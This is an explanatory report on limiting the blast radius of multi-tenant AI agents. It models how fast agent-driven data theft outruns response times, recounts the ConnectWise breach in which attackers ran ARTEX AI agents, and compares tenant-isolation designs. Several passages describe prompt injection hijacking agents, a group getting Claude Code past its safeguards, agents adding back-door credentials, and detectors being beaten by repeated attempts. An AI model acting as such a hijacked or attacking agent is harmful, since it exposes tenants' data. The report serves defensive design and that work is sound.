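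*Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) averages over every possible starting point. Suppose the booking vendor has 200 single-tenant agents and adds one support agent that covers all 200 tenants. The average reach across the 201 agents is just under 2 tenants, but an attacker who can choose where to start will choose the support agent and reach all 200.

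Other measures use components or distances instead of counting tenants. *MemSentry* (2026) uses the share of a system's components that an attack affects, so a database holding every tenant's records counts the same as a calendar. *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (2025) scores an identity in Microsoft's cloud by the greatest distance between any two of its permissions in the organisation's structure. If all 200 tenants sat side by side in that structure, an agent with access to two would score the same as an agent with access to all 200. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) also uses distance, but calculates both a direct and an effective radius for each agent. In one of its examples, the effective radius is four times the direct one, which suggests how much a measure can miss if it considers only an agent's own permissions.

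Commercial tools draw the graph, within limits. The blast radius view in Defender, Microsoft's security portal, shows possible paths from a compromised node to targets the organisation has marked as critical. It follows paths for at most five steps in the cloud and three in systems that combine the cloud with a company's own machines. For comparison, a warehouse account in the invented example is four steps from the agent, through the agent's credential, the tickets and the key. The view also relies on known attack methods and leaves out any path that includes something the user isn't allowed to see. Microsoft describes the result as an approximation of an attack's full reach.

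Obsidian Security says that roughly 90% of agents have more permissions than they need and that agents move about 16 times as much data as people do. It gives no method for either number and sells products that address the problem, so both are best treated as advertising. Even if the 90% figure were accurate, it would be a poor measure of blast radius, because it counts an agent with access to one unnecessary folder the same as an agent with access to 199 unnecessary tenants.

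In a federated system, perhaps nobody can draw the whole graph. The booking vendor can see its own agents and credentials, but only the tenant and the warehouse company can see what a leaked key opens. Reid and colleagues observe that when agents interact across organisations, some failures lie beyond the controls of any single one. Similarly, some of the graph's arrows lie outside any single company's records, so a company that calculates its blast radius from its own records alone will tend to underestimate it.

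## How does machine speed change the calculation?

Copying data takes time, so the loss depends on how fast the attacker works and how soon someone cuts off the access, as well as the blast radius. A person working by hand usually loses access before copying every record within reach, but an AI agent may copy them all before anyone has read the first alert.

### Adding time to the blast radius

Suppose an attacker can reach $N$ records and copies them at a rate $r$. The response time $T$ runs from the first malicious action until the compromised access stops working. The number of records lost is then

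$$L(T) = \min(N,\ r \times T)$$

The saturation time is how long the attacker needs to take everything:

$$T_{\text{sat}} = \frac{N}{r}$$

A defender who responds after the saturation time has not kept any records from the attacker.

The booking vendor's shared support agent covers 200 tenants and 10 million records. Suppose the vendor needs 60 minutes to notice an attack and cancel the agent's credential. One attacker copies a page of 200 records by hand every 30 seconds. Another uses an AI agent that makes 50 requests a second, each returning 200 records.

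| | Person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Records copied per minute | 400 | 600,000 |
| Saturation time for all 200 tenants | About 17 days without a break | About 17 minutes |
| Loss with a 60-minute response | 24,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Loss with a 30-minute response | 12,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Saturation time for one tenant | 125 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Loss with one credential per tenant and a 60-minute response | 24,000 | 50,000 |

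If the vendor responds in 30 minutes instead of an hour, the person takes half as many records, but the agent still takes all of them. To keep half the records from the agent, the vendor would have to respond in a little over 8 minutes.

Giving each tenant its own credential, by contrast, cuts the loss to an agent with one stolen credential from 10 million records to 50,000. The agent still copies all of that tenant's records in 5 seconds, too fast for any human to respond. The change doesn't reduce the loss to a human attacker, who can't finish copying even one tenant's records in an hour. A vendor that considered only human attackers could reasonably have spent its money on a faster response and left the credential's reach alone. Against the agent, only narrower reach helps, unless the vendor can also slow the agent down.

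The vendor's average response time can be misleading too. Suppose the vendor responds in 10 minutes half the time and in 110 minutes the other half, for an average of 60. The agent takes 6 million records in the quick cases and all 10 million in the slow ones. If the vendor then cut its slow responses from 110 minutes to 50, its average would fall to 30 minutes, but the agent would still take just as many records.

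A person working by hand looks more dangerous when we count the tenants reached. An attacker may want only one page from each tenant, such as the list of administrators. A person could collect that page from 120 tenants in an hour and from all 200 in 100 minutes. The agent would need 4 seconds for all 200. So a credential that covers 200 tenants was already a serious risk before AI agents, at least when a small amount of each tenant's data was worth stealing.

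### What sets an agent's pace

An agent would work much more slowly than fifty requests a second if its language model had to choose each request. If the model needs 5 seconds to read each result and write the next tool call, the agent would copy 2,400 records a minute and take almost three days to copy all 10 million.

An attacker can get around this by running 250 copies of the agent in parallel. The work divides easily, because copying one tenant's bookings doesn't depend on having copied another's. It is cheaper to have the model write a short program that requests one page after another. The program runs as fast as the network and the booking service allow, so the model's own speed hardly matters.

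Most services limit how many requests a client can send. If the booking service allowed each credential 5 requests a second, the agent would need 2 hours and 47 minutes to take every record, and would have 3.6 million after an hour. But the effect depends on whether the limit applies to each credential or each tenant. If the service allowed 5 requests a second for each tenant, an attacker able to send 1,000 requests a second could work on all 200 tenants at once and finish in 50 seconds.

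Agents also make mistakes. They may misread a table, try tools they have no permission to use, or spend time on a system that contains nothing useful. Failed requests lower the rate, and wrong turns at the beginning delay the copying. If the delay is $d$, the loss becomes

$$L(T) = \min\big(N,\ r \times \max(0,\ T - d)\big)$$

An agent that wastes 20 minutes before finding the right tool still finishes in 37 minutes, well within the hour. But if the vendor responds in 30 minutes, the agent's delay protects 4 million records.

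Destroying data can be much quicker than copying it. Reading a tenant's 50,000 records takes 250 requests, but a single request may be enough to delete the database that holds them. At 50 requests a second, an agent with permission to delete databases could delete all 200 in 4 seconds. The vendor may be able to restore them from backups, but it can't make data confidential again once someone has copied it. Microsoft's *Threat intelligence* page describes agent-driven attacks on its Azure cloud, under the name Storm-3168, in which attackers used compromised service principals to explore customers' systems, gain more credentials and delete resources.

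An attacker can also use one request to create a new credential, which may keep working after the vendor cancels the original. The relevant response time therefore runs until all of the attacker's access stops. The October 2026 compromise of a backup service involved both the speed of automated attackers and their use of new credentials.

### The ConnectWise compromise

ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers. Its Cloud Backup service, formerly called SkyKick, backs up customers' Microsoft 365 data. The application is multi-tenant, and it has broad permissions because it must read mailboxes, files and directories to copy them, and write to them to restore them.

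An attacker used a stolen credential for this application to sign in to customers' tenants. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) relays the findings of Huntress, a security company that investigated the sign-ins. The credential was a client assertion, a signed statement that an application uses to prove its identity. It belonged to ConnectWise's own Microsoft tenant, so customers could not have exposed it. It worked in every tenant that had consented to the application, without a user or a second sign-in factor.

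Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to a group aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft gives provisional names to groups it is still studying, and it calls this one Storm-0940. According to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), the group gained control of several ConnectWise application identities and exploited them with a program called ARTEX.

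ARTEX is an open-source framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A Chinese developer published it in July 2026. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), which summarises research by the cloud security company Wiz, explains how it works:

1. A human operator supplies a target and an objective.
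2. A planner agent picks the next step.
3. Worker agents carry it out with ordinary hacking tools, such as a program that scans a network for open services.
4. The results go into a shared graph of systems and findings, which the planner uses to pick the next step.

ARTEX works with any language model. The developer closed the source code on 8 October because criminals were misusing it, but others had already made more than 12,000 copies of the project.

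The attack and ConnectWise's response went roughly as follows:

- **11 to 14 October.** Storm-0940 tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports more than 151,000 failed attempts and no success.
- **15 October.** Between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, Huntress found, someone used the Cloud Backup application's identity to request access tokens for one customer tenant after another, a few seconds apart.
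- **16 October.** ConnectWise detected the breach, according to McCallion (2026), in *ConnectWise breach*. But Burke (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO Sees 'Light At End Of Tunnel'*, implies that its investigation began two days earlier.
- **17 October.** ConnectWise reported unauthorized application identities and suspended Cloud Backup and two related services for thousands of service providers.
- **19 October.** ConnectWise had seen no suspicious activity in its environment for more than 24 hours.
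- **28 October.** Cloud Backup was fully back in operation, as Kovar (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO*, reports.

ConnectWise said it had observed "no successful threat activity" in its own environments. That may be true of the systems it was describing, but it doesn't mean the attack started with customers. Decipher's *Ongoing Microsoft 365 Campaign Abuses ConnectWise App* (2026) places the compromised credential within the vendor's infrastructure. Microsoft said the attack didn't result from any compromise of or vulnerability in its own products.

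### How many tenants did the attackers reach?

The most widely repeated number is 2,250 tenants, which is the number the attackers tried to enter. Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, notes that Microsoft didn't disclose how many they compromised. Other counts are much lower:

| Number of tenants | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 2,250 | Tenants the attackers tried to access with ConnectWise application credentials, according to Microsoft |
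| More than 1,000 | Tenants where Huntress saw sign-in activity from the attackers' infrastructure |
| More than 300 | Tenants where those sign-ins appeared to succeed |
| 162 | Tenants where Huntress had confirmed unauthorized sign-ins by the evening of 16 October |

Even 300 may be too high a count of breached tenants. A Huntress analyst told Burke that some of the 300 didn't have the application, so a successful sign-in didn't always give the attackers access. But Huntress doesn't see every Microsoft customer, so the true number could be higher than its count.

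Access also doesn't prove theft. Huntress examined one tenant's audit log in detail and found no sign that anyone had opened mail or files. But the log doesn't record when an application reads the directory of users and groups, so such reads could have gone unnoticed. Microsoft did find evidence of further activity in several customers' environments, where the agents explored directories, changed application credentials and altered groups and privileged roles.

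Microsoft's summary gives the figure of 2,250 tenants together with a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, as if the group had gone through the tenants at that speed. But in Kapko's more detailed account, that rate was the peak of the failed password guessing in the days before. At that rate, the attackers could have tried each of the 2,250 tenants once in 47 seconds. Huntress saw a slower pace, with a few seconds between tenants. One tenant every 4 seconds would be about 2,100 over the period Huntress recorded, which is close to Microsoft's total, though the attempts Microsoft counted may have gone on for longer.

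The password guessing also shows how little a high rate of attempts can achieve. Services commonly lock an account after several wrong passwords. According to Microsoft figures quoted in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026), nearly 98% of the activity consisted of lockout responses, and 48 accounts each received more than 1,000 failed attempts. The attackers were mostly sending passwords to accounts that were already locked. With the ConnectWise credential, they had no passwords to guess and got much further at a much lower rate of sign-ins.

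### Two hours against two days

ConnectWise suspended its services about two days after the first sign-ins that Huntress dated. The run through customers' tenants had taken less than two and a half hours. A one-day response would not have stopped that run, though it might have limited what the attackers did afterwards in individual tenants. A person spending 5 minutes on each of the 2,250 tenants would have needed almost eight days without sleep, and would have reached about 580 of them before the shutdown.

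An automated attacker can quickly prepare for the loss of its first credential. In one tenant, at 03:44 UTC on 15 October, a different ConnectWise application gave itself the Global Administrator role. A script then added new secrets to two other applications, a tool for managed service providers and Huntress's own security product. The sequence took about five minutes, and the new secrets were valid until 2028. Huntress hasn't established that the same attacker was responsible, because the activity came two and a half hours before the main run and the log didn't record a source address.

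Suspending Cloud Backup would not have cancelled those two secrets. Microsoft warned that changes like these can remain as back doors after a company has dealt with the original application. The service provider's tool may also widen the breach by giving access to that provider's other customers, including some that never used ConnectWise's backup service.

Recovery was slower than the attack. ConnectWise needed its partners to grant the applications access again. Burke (2026) reports in *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running* that this takes 5 to 10 minutes per tenant. Every thousand tenants would therefore require 83 to 167 hours of work, though many providers could do it at the same time. Checking each tenant for new secrets and roles would take longer.

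The case is good evidence that one vendor's credentials can give attackers access to hundreds of customers' tenants within hours. By comparison, the attacker in the Salesloft Drift thefts had used stolen tokens for at least ten days. The attackers in this case used their own AI agents, impersonated a backup application, and didn't need to hijack a model through prompt injection, so the case isn't evidence that attackers can turn a customer's agent against other tenants. However, an AI agent registered as a multi-tenant application would have been vulnerable to the same theft.

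The attackers' speed also doesn't carry over directly to a hijacked agent. Storm-0940 could run as many agents as it could pay for and give them any tools it liked, while a hijacked support agent has only the tools its owner provided. If it can't run code and needs a model call for every page of records, its speed may be closer to that of the three-day agent than the 17-minute one, unless the attacker can also get it to disclose its credential.

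### How quickly do AI-run intrusions succeed?

The ConnectWise attack was part of a larger campaign. Since September 2026, Storm-0940 had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations, including some in government, defence, finance and energy. Microsoft said most of the targeting failed, but that in several attacks the group gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it.

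A month later, the fastest cases were even faster. *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some groups using ARTEX had gained privileged access within minutes of their first probe. These times come from selected successes and leave out failures and slower successes, so defenders can't use them to estimate how much time they would have to respond to a typical attack. They also cover only the time to privileged access, which may come well before any data leaves.

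The head of a company that makes software for managing Microsoft 365 told Burke that hackers using AI were moving "1,000 times faster", but he gave no data. He also runs a business that insures service providers against cyberattacks.

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names five groups besides Storm-0940 that have adopted the ARTEX framework, including groups linked to China and North Korea. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that one of them, Storm-3358, is after money and began using ARTEX against financial companies in October. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes another campaign that combined ARTEX with the Chinese model DeepSeek and a second commercial model. Arete, a firm that helps companies respond to attacks, was tracking about 4,100 internet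 addresses that might be running ARTEX. That number gives some idea of how far the software has spread, but little idea of how many attacks succeed.

An earlier campaign had already shown that an AI agent could do most of the work of an intrusion. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into attacking other organisations. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) says the group tried to infiltrate roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. The agents were again the attackers' own tools, although the attackers had to bypass Claude's safeguards to use them.

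The 2025 campaign, with thirty targets and a few successes, was much smaller than the ConnectWise campaign. Its attackers had to find a way into each organisation, whereas Storm-0940 had a credential that many organisations had already agreed to trust, so it needed only another sign-in request for each further tenant. The multi-tenant credential probably explains more of the difference in scale than any improvement in AI between the two campaigns.

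### Weren't scripts already this fast?

A short program without any AI can send 50 requests a second. The invented agent's timings would all be the same if a person had written the script, and attackers have used scripts for decades. The attackers in the 2026 breach that Microsoft (2026) attributes to Storm-2949 automated their requests with a custom Python script. Mollema's estimate that someone could have prepared within minutes to compromise most Entra tenants didn't involve AI either.

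The ConnectWise evidence partly supports this objection. Huntress thought the steady movement from tenant to tenant looked like a script working through a list of targets. In *AI, Scripts, Operator*, Huntress later reported that its records were consistent with Microsoft's view that an AI agent drove the attack, and described the activity as "scripted tooling, steered by an operator". Those descriptions are compatible, because an agent can write a script and run it. It is hard to tell from the requests a server receives whether a model or a person wrote the script.

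Most of the techniques are also old. Microsoft says ARTEX introduces no new kinds of attack. Huntress' *Reflecting on AI in 2025* describes attackers using AI to quickly write scripts that combine known commands, often with careless copying errors. On this view, AI has mainly made existing methods available to more people and faster to prepare.

Preparation time can decide how much a victim loses, though. In the formula with a delay, the script determines the rate $r$, and the delay $d$ depends on how long the attacker takes to work out what the script should do. Suppose a human attacker needs two hours to study the booking system and write a script. If the vendor cuts off access after one hour, the attacker gets nothing, however fast the script would have run. An AI agent that does the same preparation in 20 minutes can run an identical script and have all 10 million records 37 minutes after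 it starts preparing.

The evidence that agents reduce this delay is strongest for adapting to a target and combining several steps. In the attacks on software vendors that Wiz investigated, ARTEX began downloading an application's code, configuration files and interface documentation minutes after first contact. It then looked for ways around the login and for routes to customer data. Arete says ARTEX can keep probing after failures and change its tactics until it finds a weakness. A fixed script stops or repeats the same mistake when a system differs from what its author expected. The constant probing may set off alerts, but Arete thinks the speed leaves defenders little time to act on them.

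Agents seem to contribute less to the choice of victims. ARTEX's operator supplies the target. In the campaign Anthropic reported, a human selected and prioritised the organisations before handing over to the AI, according to SecurityBrief UK. Once inside, however, an agent can decide which account, application or credential to try next. Microsoft says that in some ConnectWise customers' tenants, the agents signed in, then explored the directory and changed credentials and roles. It is unclear how many of those decisions a human operator made.

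The best test would be to compare the same group's attacks with and without agents, and Storm-0940's history comes closest to allowing this. Microsoft (2024) observed that the group sometimes used stolen passwords on the same day that an allied network of hacked devices obtained them. Two years later, the group sometimes had privileged access within three hours of choosing a target. We can't use these intervals to measure how much ARTEX added, because they start and end at different points and the 2024 report doesn't show how long the group needed to gain privileges after using the passwords.

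Agents probably help an attacker least when all the tenants are set up alike. The booking vendor keeps every hotel's reservations in the same form, so a script that copies one tenant's records will work on all 200. Microsoft 365 customers have different applications, administrators and security settings, so a script that gains control of one tenant may fail in the next. One person who needed two hours to study each of 200 such tenants would take 400 hours. Twenty agents working in parallel, at 20 minutes a tenant, would finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes.

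The same applies to credentials that an attacker finds along the way. A simple search can pick out the keys that four of the booking vendor's tenants pasted into support tickets. A person or an agent then has to recognise that the keys belong to an outside data warehouse, learn how its interface works and find the 2 million records that each key opens. An agent that did this while copying the bookings would have 18 million records to take instead of 10 million, and at the same rate it would need 30 minutes.

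## Which designs keep an agent inside one tenant, and what do they cost?

A hijacked agent may copy a tenant's records within seconds, so the most dependable limits are those a provider sets before any attack. Baig and colleagues describe and measure a set of these limits in their hotel system. In their experiment, removing the hotel number from a tool was not enough on its own, because twelve agents altered the session record. The full design prevents this and fixes several other weaknesses.

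### How the hotel system confines an agent

The design has five parts:

1. No tool takes a hotel number. The model can ask for reservations by status or date, but it can't use the request to reach a hotel outside the account.
2. The server reads the account's list of hotels from a token signed by the identity provider, and rejects the token if anyone has changed it. A proxy strips out any other statement of who the caller is.
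3. Code below the tools adds the hotel filter to every query, so the developer of a new tool can't leave it out.
4. The same code filters every other table that the query draws on.
5. A single function redacts personal data from all results before the model sees them.

Developers often miss the fourth part. Suppose a query fetches the Lisbon hotel's reservations and looks up each guest in a second table. A filter on the reservations doesn't restrict the guest table. In the system that Baig and colleagues studied, hotels share a guest registry, so a booking at one hotel may point to a record that another hotel created. About two fifths of the links between tables crossed a hotel boundary at least once. The worst link did so in 15.72% of its rows. Every cross-hotel record the researchers inspected contained a name and a phone number. Filtering both tables stops this leak, but a receptionist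 may then find a returning guest's details missing.

Small errors in reading the token can also matter. The developers found that their code accepted digits from other scripts, such as Devanagari, and converted them to ordinary numbers, so two groups that looked different to an administrator could have given access to the same hotel.

The redaction function masks phone numbers and email addresses and reduces dates of birth to the year. It leaves guests' names visible because the front desk needs them, so a hijacked agent could still leak the names of one hotel's guests.

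### Filtering in the application or in the database

The hotel filter can be in the application or the database. In the application version, all queries must pass through one module, which raises an error if a developer gives it raw query text. But the application's database account can still read every table. In the database version, the account can read only views, which are filtered versions of the tables.

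| | Filter in the application | Filter in the database |
|---|---|---|
| A developer forgets the filter | The program stops with an error | The database applies it anyway |
| Code bypasses the filter | It can read every tenant's rows | The database refuses the query |
| Changes to the database | None | A view for each table and restricted accounts |

The hotel company uses the application version. Baig and colleagues tried the database version only on a local copy, because changing the production database required approval. They analysed the server's code and found no tool that bypassed the module, but a later code change could introduce one.

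Some databases have this kind of filter built in, called row-level security. *Multi-Tenant AI Agents* (2026), a post by Cockroach Labs, which sells such a database, explains how it works. An administrator attaches a policy to a table, and the application sets the current tenant at the start of each transaction. The database then returns only that tenant's rows and blocks any write of a row labelled as another tenant's. Members of the database's administrator role bypass the policy, so agents must not connect with that role.

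Cockroach Labs says prompt injection can't override the boundary, but this depends on who sets the current tenant. In the company's sample code, the function that retrieves an agent's memories takes the tenant as an argument. If the model supplied that argument, the database would filter for whichever tenant the attacker wanted. An agent that writes its own database queries could also change the current-tenant setting. According to Baig and colleagues, SQL Server can lock this setting for the life of a connection, but MySQL, which the hotel company uses, can't.

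### What the filter costs

Filtering rows can be slow when an account covers several hotels. The database version of the filter keeps the account's list of hotels in the session, and the obvious way to check a row is to pass its hotel number to a function that searches the list. The database then can't use its index to go straight to the right rows. With three hotels, such a query on the largest indexed table took 5,781 milliseconds. Baig and colleagues rewrote it to turn the list into a small temporary table and match rows against that, which cut the time to 101 milliseconds. This works only for tables with an index on the hotel number, and about a fifth of the tables had none.

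The application filter that the company uses took 452 milliseconds for three hotels, compared with 65 for a filter on the hotel number alone. A condition that excludes deleted records accounted for 346 of the extra 387 milliseconds, so most of the delay didn't come from keeping tenants apart. No index covered both the hotel number and the deletion date, so the database had to fetch each row to check its deletion date. The researchers expect a combined index to remove most of this delay, but they couldn't test it because their copy of the database was read-only.

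The missing index does more harm as an account covers more hotels:

| Hotels in the account | Application filter | Query form used by the database version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,378 ms | 186 ms |
| 3 | 444 ms | 383 ms |
| 10 | 1,065 ms | 892 ms |
| 15 | 10,005 ms | Not measured |
| 20 | 10,117 ms | 1,549 ms |

Somewhere between 10 and 15 hotels, the database's query planner, which decides how to run each query, stops using the hotel index and does a much larger search. The database version doesn't have this problem, so it was both safer and faster here, though other databases may behave differently.

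Opening a new database connection for each request added 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical filtered query. The company does this because a reused connection could carry one caller's list of hotels over to the next caller. The test ran over a private network link, so the delay would be shorter for a server next to the database. Reusing connections and resetting the list each time would also be faster, but a failed reset could expose another tenant's data without raising an error.

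The filter can also make answers incomplete. In one busy table, more than three quarters of the rows had no hotel number, so the filter hid them from everyone. An agent that calculated a total from that table could get it very wrong, even if it leaked no data.

### Filtering a shared document search

In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested a similar filter for document searches. They work at Red Hat and ran the test on OGX, the open-source framework in which they implemented their design. The experiment used three invented tenants with 100 documents each and a mock login service that matched tokens to tenants.

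The experiment compared four arrangements, with the filter on or off and the agent's loop of model and tool calls running on either the customer's side or the server. Each arrangement was tested with 300 searches for another tenant's documents and 90 attempts at prompt injection. A search counted as a leak if it returned any passage from the wrong tenant.

| Where the agent's loop runs | Filter | Ordinary cross-tenant searches that leaked | Injection attempts that leaked |
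|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's side | Off | 98–100% | 72 of 90 |
| Server | Off | 98–100% | 56 of 90 |
| Customer's side | On | 0% | 0 of 90 |
| Server | On | 0% | 0 of 90 |

The leak rates without the filter are unsurprising because the search ranked passages by relevance, regardless of who owned them. The zero leak rates with the filter also follow from the design, as long as the ownership labels and the login are correct. The experiment is good evidence that the filter worked in this software, but it doesn't measure how often real services leak.

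With the filter on, the loop scored zero whether it ran on the server or on the customer's side. Arceo and Narsing recommend the server because a compromised program on the customer's side could skip the filtered search and call an unfiltered one. The filter and its login check added about 19 milliseconds. Running the loop on the server added about 3 seconds to a request and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle under heavy load.

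The filter also has to run at the right time. Some search software finds the closest passages among all tenants' documents, then removes other tenants' passages. In a large index, this may leave nothing. With 100 passages in the index, the software found all the relevant ones, but with 50,000 it found only 0.2%, though no data leaked. Databases that filter during the search avoid this loss of results.

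### A separate model for each tenant

A provider can go further and run a separate copy of the language model for each tenant. In *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a company whose personnel, finance and research departments each had their own model and document store. They prompted each department's model for the other departments' secrets and obtained none.

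The researchers also ran 55 tests against the systems around the models and found two kinds of failure that separate models can't prevent. Two of 35 attempts to get into a department's document store succeeded, through weak or leaked passwords. Two of 20 log entries exposed another department's information.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the hardware for one copy of a large model costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even at $20,000 a copy, the booking vendor with 200 tenants would need $4 million to give each one its own copy. Arceo and Narsing argue that tenants can safely share a model if the server controls what enters its context window, because a model can't repeat a document it has never received. Their argument doesn't apply to a model trained on tenants' data, and they exclude timing attacks on shared caches. Giving each tenant a separate cache can prevent those attacks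 and costs much less than separate models.

### From forty hotels to one

None of these filters solves the hotel group's original problem. Its account covers forty hotels, so the signed token lists all forty and the filter allows them all. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their design limits an agent to what its account can access, which may be more than the tenant it is working in. Removing the hotel number may expose more data, because a request for reservations can then return rows from every hotel in the token.

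When a task concerns one hotel, the agent can pick it from a list of the account's hotels, and the server checks that the chosen hotel is on the list. But this gives the choice back to the model, so a guest's note could lead it to pick hotel 31 instead.

The agent's token therefore has to cover only the tenant the agent is working for, and something other than the model has to choose that tenant. If a manager opens hotel 12's page and asks a question, the web application can identify the hotel from the page. A support system can identify the customer from the ticket. The agent can then receive a token for that tenant, and an attacker who hijacks the agent can reach one hotel instead of forty.

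Tokens should also expire soon after the task. If a support agent starts work for $\lambda$ different tenants an hour and each token lasts $\tau$ hours, the number of tenants with a valid token at any time averages

$$n = \lambda \times \tau$$

An agent that serves 30 tenants an hour has about 30 valid tokens at once if each token lasts an hour, and two or three if each lasts five minutes. An attacker who gets into the software that stores the tokens can use the ones that are still valid. If the attacker remains there, they can also collect new tokens as they arrive, and may eventually reach every tenant the agent serves.

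### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

Companies can get such tokens through token exchange, an OAuth standard set out by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. A program sends an authorization server one token and receives another. Jones gives the example of a service that receives a token with a request and trades it for a narrower one before calling another service. For the hotel group, it could work like this:

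1. A manager signs in and gets a token for all forty hotels. The web application keeps it away from the agent.
2. She opens hotel 12 and asks a question. The application asks the authorization server for a token that can only read hotel 12's reservations for five minutes.
3. The authorization server checks that she may see hotel 12 and issues the token.
4. The agent's tools use the new token. If a guest's note makes the model ask for hotel 31, the booking service refuses.

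The standard defines the request and the response, but the booking service has to define a permission that covers a single hotel and check it on every request.

A token can also name its audience, meaning the service that should accept it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a program to name the MCP server it wants a token for, and requires servers to reject tokens meant for others. Servers also must not pass on tokens they receive. A compromised booking server therefore couldn't use its callers' tokens at the payroll server. But these rules apply only to systems that use MCP's authorization, which is optional. Audience limits also depend on the authorization server supporting them, according to security guidance from the Model Context Protocol (2026).

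A token's audience is usually a whole server, which may hold the data of a thousand hotels. A provider could give each hotel its own server address, so that a token for the Lisbon hotel's address wouldn't work at the Porto hotel's. Otherwise, the token needs another way to identify the hotel. Using an ordinary list of permissions could let access accumulate, because under MCP a program that needs a new permission should request it together with those it already had. An agent that worked through forty hotels in one session could end up with a token for all forty.

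### Credentials for one task

OAuth permissions are usually too broad to describe a specific task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a permission to transfer money that can't specify $100 to Bob. A proposed extension adds these details to the permission, but then each call needs its own permission, and a user who has to approve every step loses much of the benefit of an agent.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests tokens that list the actions and resources a task needs. The service checks every request against the list, so a token might allow an agent to read hotel 12's reservations and nothing else. The researchers wrote the lists themselves, but a company would need to produce one for every task. If it let a model derive the list from text an attacker could influence, the attacker might be able to expand it.

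The same experiment includes tokens tied to a secret key. The program signs each request with the key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The software passed all eight of the researchers' checks, including tests with a stolen token and a replayed signature. Such tokens could have made the Drift thefts much harder, unless the thief had also obtained the keys. But they don't stop a hijacked agent whose own software signs its requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that having the key doesn't prove that the model chose a tool for an authorized purpose.

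Keeping the credential away from the model also helps. In the design tested in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), the agent names a connection, and trusted software outside the agent adds the credential. A prompt injection can't make the agent reveal a credential it never had, but it can still make the agent misuse the connection.

### Which services support this?

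Support is growing for one form of token exchange between companies' applications. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), which was still a draft standard in May 2026, describes how it works. An employee signs in with her company's identity provider, which gives her AI application a signed statement addressed to another service, such as a chat system. The chat system's authorization server checks the statement and decides what access token to issue. The statement has fields for identifying the tenant on each side, but both are optional.

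The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has adopted the method as Enterprise-Managed Authorization. The project named Okta as the first identity provider to support it, and Claude and the code editor Visual Studio Code as early clients. Anthropic lists ten services that companies can connect to Claude this way: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Datadog, Figma, Granola, Linear, Notion, Slack and Supabase. In June 2026 Okta also listed Glean and Serval among the services that accept such requests. Atlassian announced its support as a private beta.

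A service on these lists doesn't necessarily issue tokens for a single task. The extension bases access on the user's groups and roles, so it limits an agent to what the user may see. For an ordinary employee that is usually one tenant, but for a group manager it may be forty hotels. The extension also removes the separate approval screen for each service, which saves work and gives administrators central control but makes the identity provider a more valuable target.

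### Could a company detect injections instead?

Many companies try to stop an injection before the agent acts on it, for instance with a detector that scans incoming text for instructions. A company can add a detector without rebuilding its database, and an alert may reveal an attack that would otherwise go unnoticed. A detector can also protect data inside the tenant the agent is working for. For example, it might stop a hijacked agent from emailing hotel 12's guest list to an attacker, which a token for hotel 12 doesn't prevent.

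An attacker can get past a detector by trying repeatedly. If the detector catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who learns from failures may do better. Some harmful requests, such as the hotel comparison in the 373-trial experiment, also contain nothing suspicious for a detector to find.

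A structural limit, such as a single-tenant token, works even if the attacker controls everything the model writes. For the booking vendor's shared agent, which covers 200 tenants, a detector would have to stop 99.5% of attacks to reduce the average loss per attack as much as such a token would. The attacks it missed would still reach all 200 tenants. Baig and colleagues recommend using both, since detection makes a hijacking less likely and isolation limits the damage. If a company can start with only one, the single-tenant token is the better choice for an agent that serves many tenants. For an agent that already serves only one, detection and limits on what it can send out may add more protection.

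### Work that needs several tenants

Agents limited to single-tenant tokens can still do much of the work for portfolio reports and managed services, because that work involves several tenants but doesn't require combining their records.

A service provider that resets passwords for 200 clients can run a separate task for each client, with a separate token and a fresh context window. An injection in one client's data then can't reach the next client's task, unless the tasks share a memory or pass text to one another.

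A portfolio report comparing occupancy across forty hotels needs a little more planning. An ordinary program can query the hotels, using a separate token for each hotel, and pass only the forty percentages to the agent that writes the report. An attacker who hijacks that agent gets the occupancy figures but no guest records. The program should accept only numbers, because free text could carry an injection from one hotel's records into the report.

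Some tasks require records from several tenants. For example, an investigator might need to trace a stolen payment card through bookings at three hotels. After a person with the right authority has named those hotels, the company could issue a short-lived, read-only token for them. A hijacked agent could read all three hotels' bookings, but not those of the other 37.

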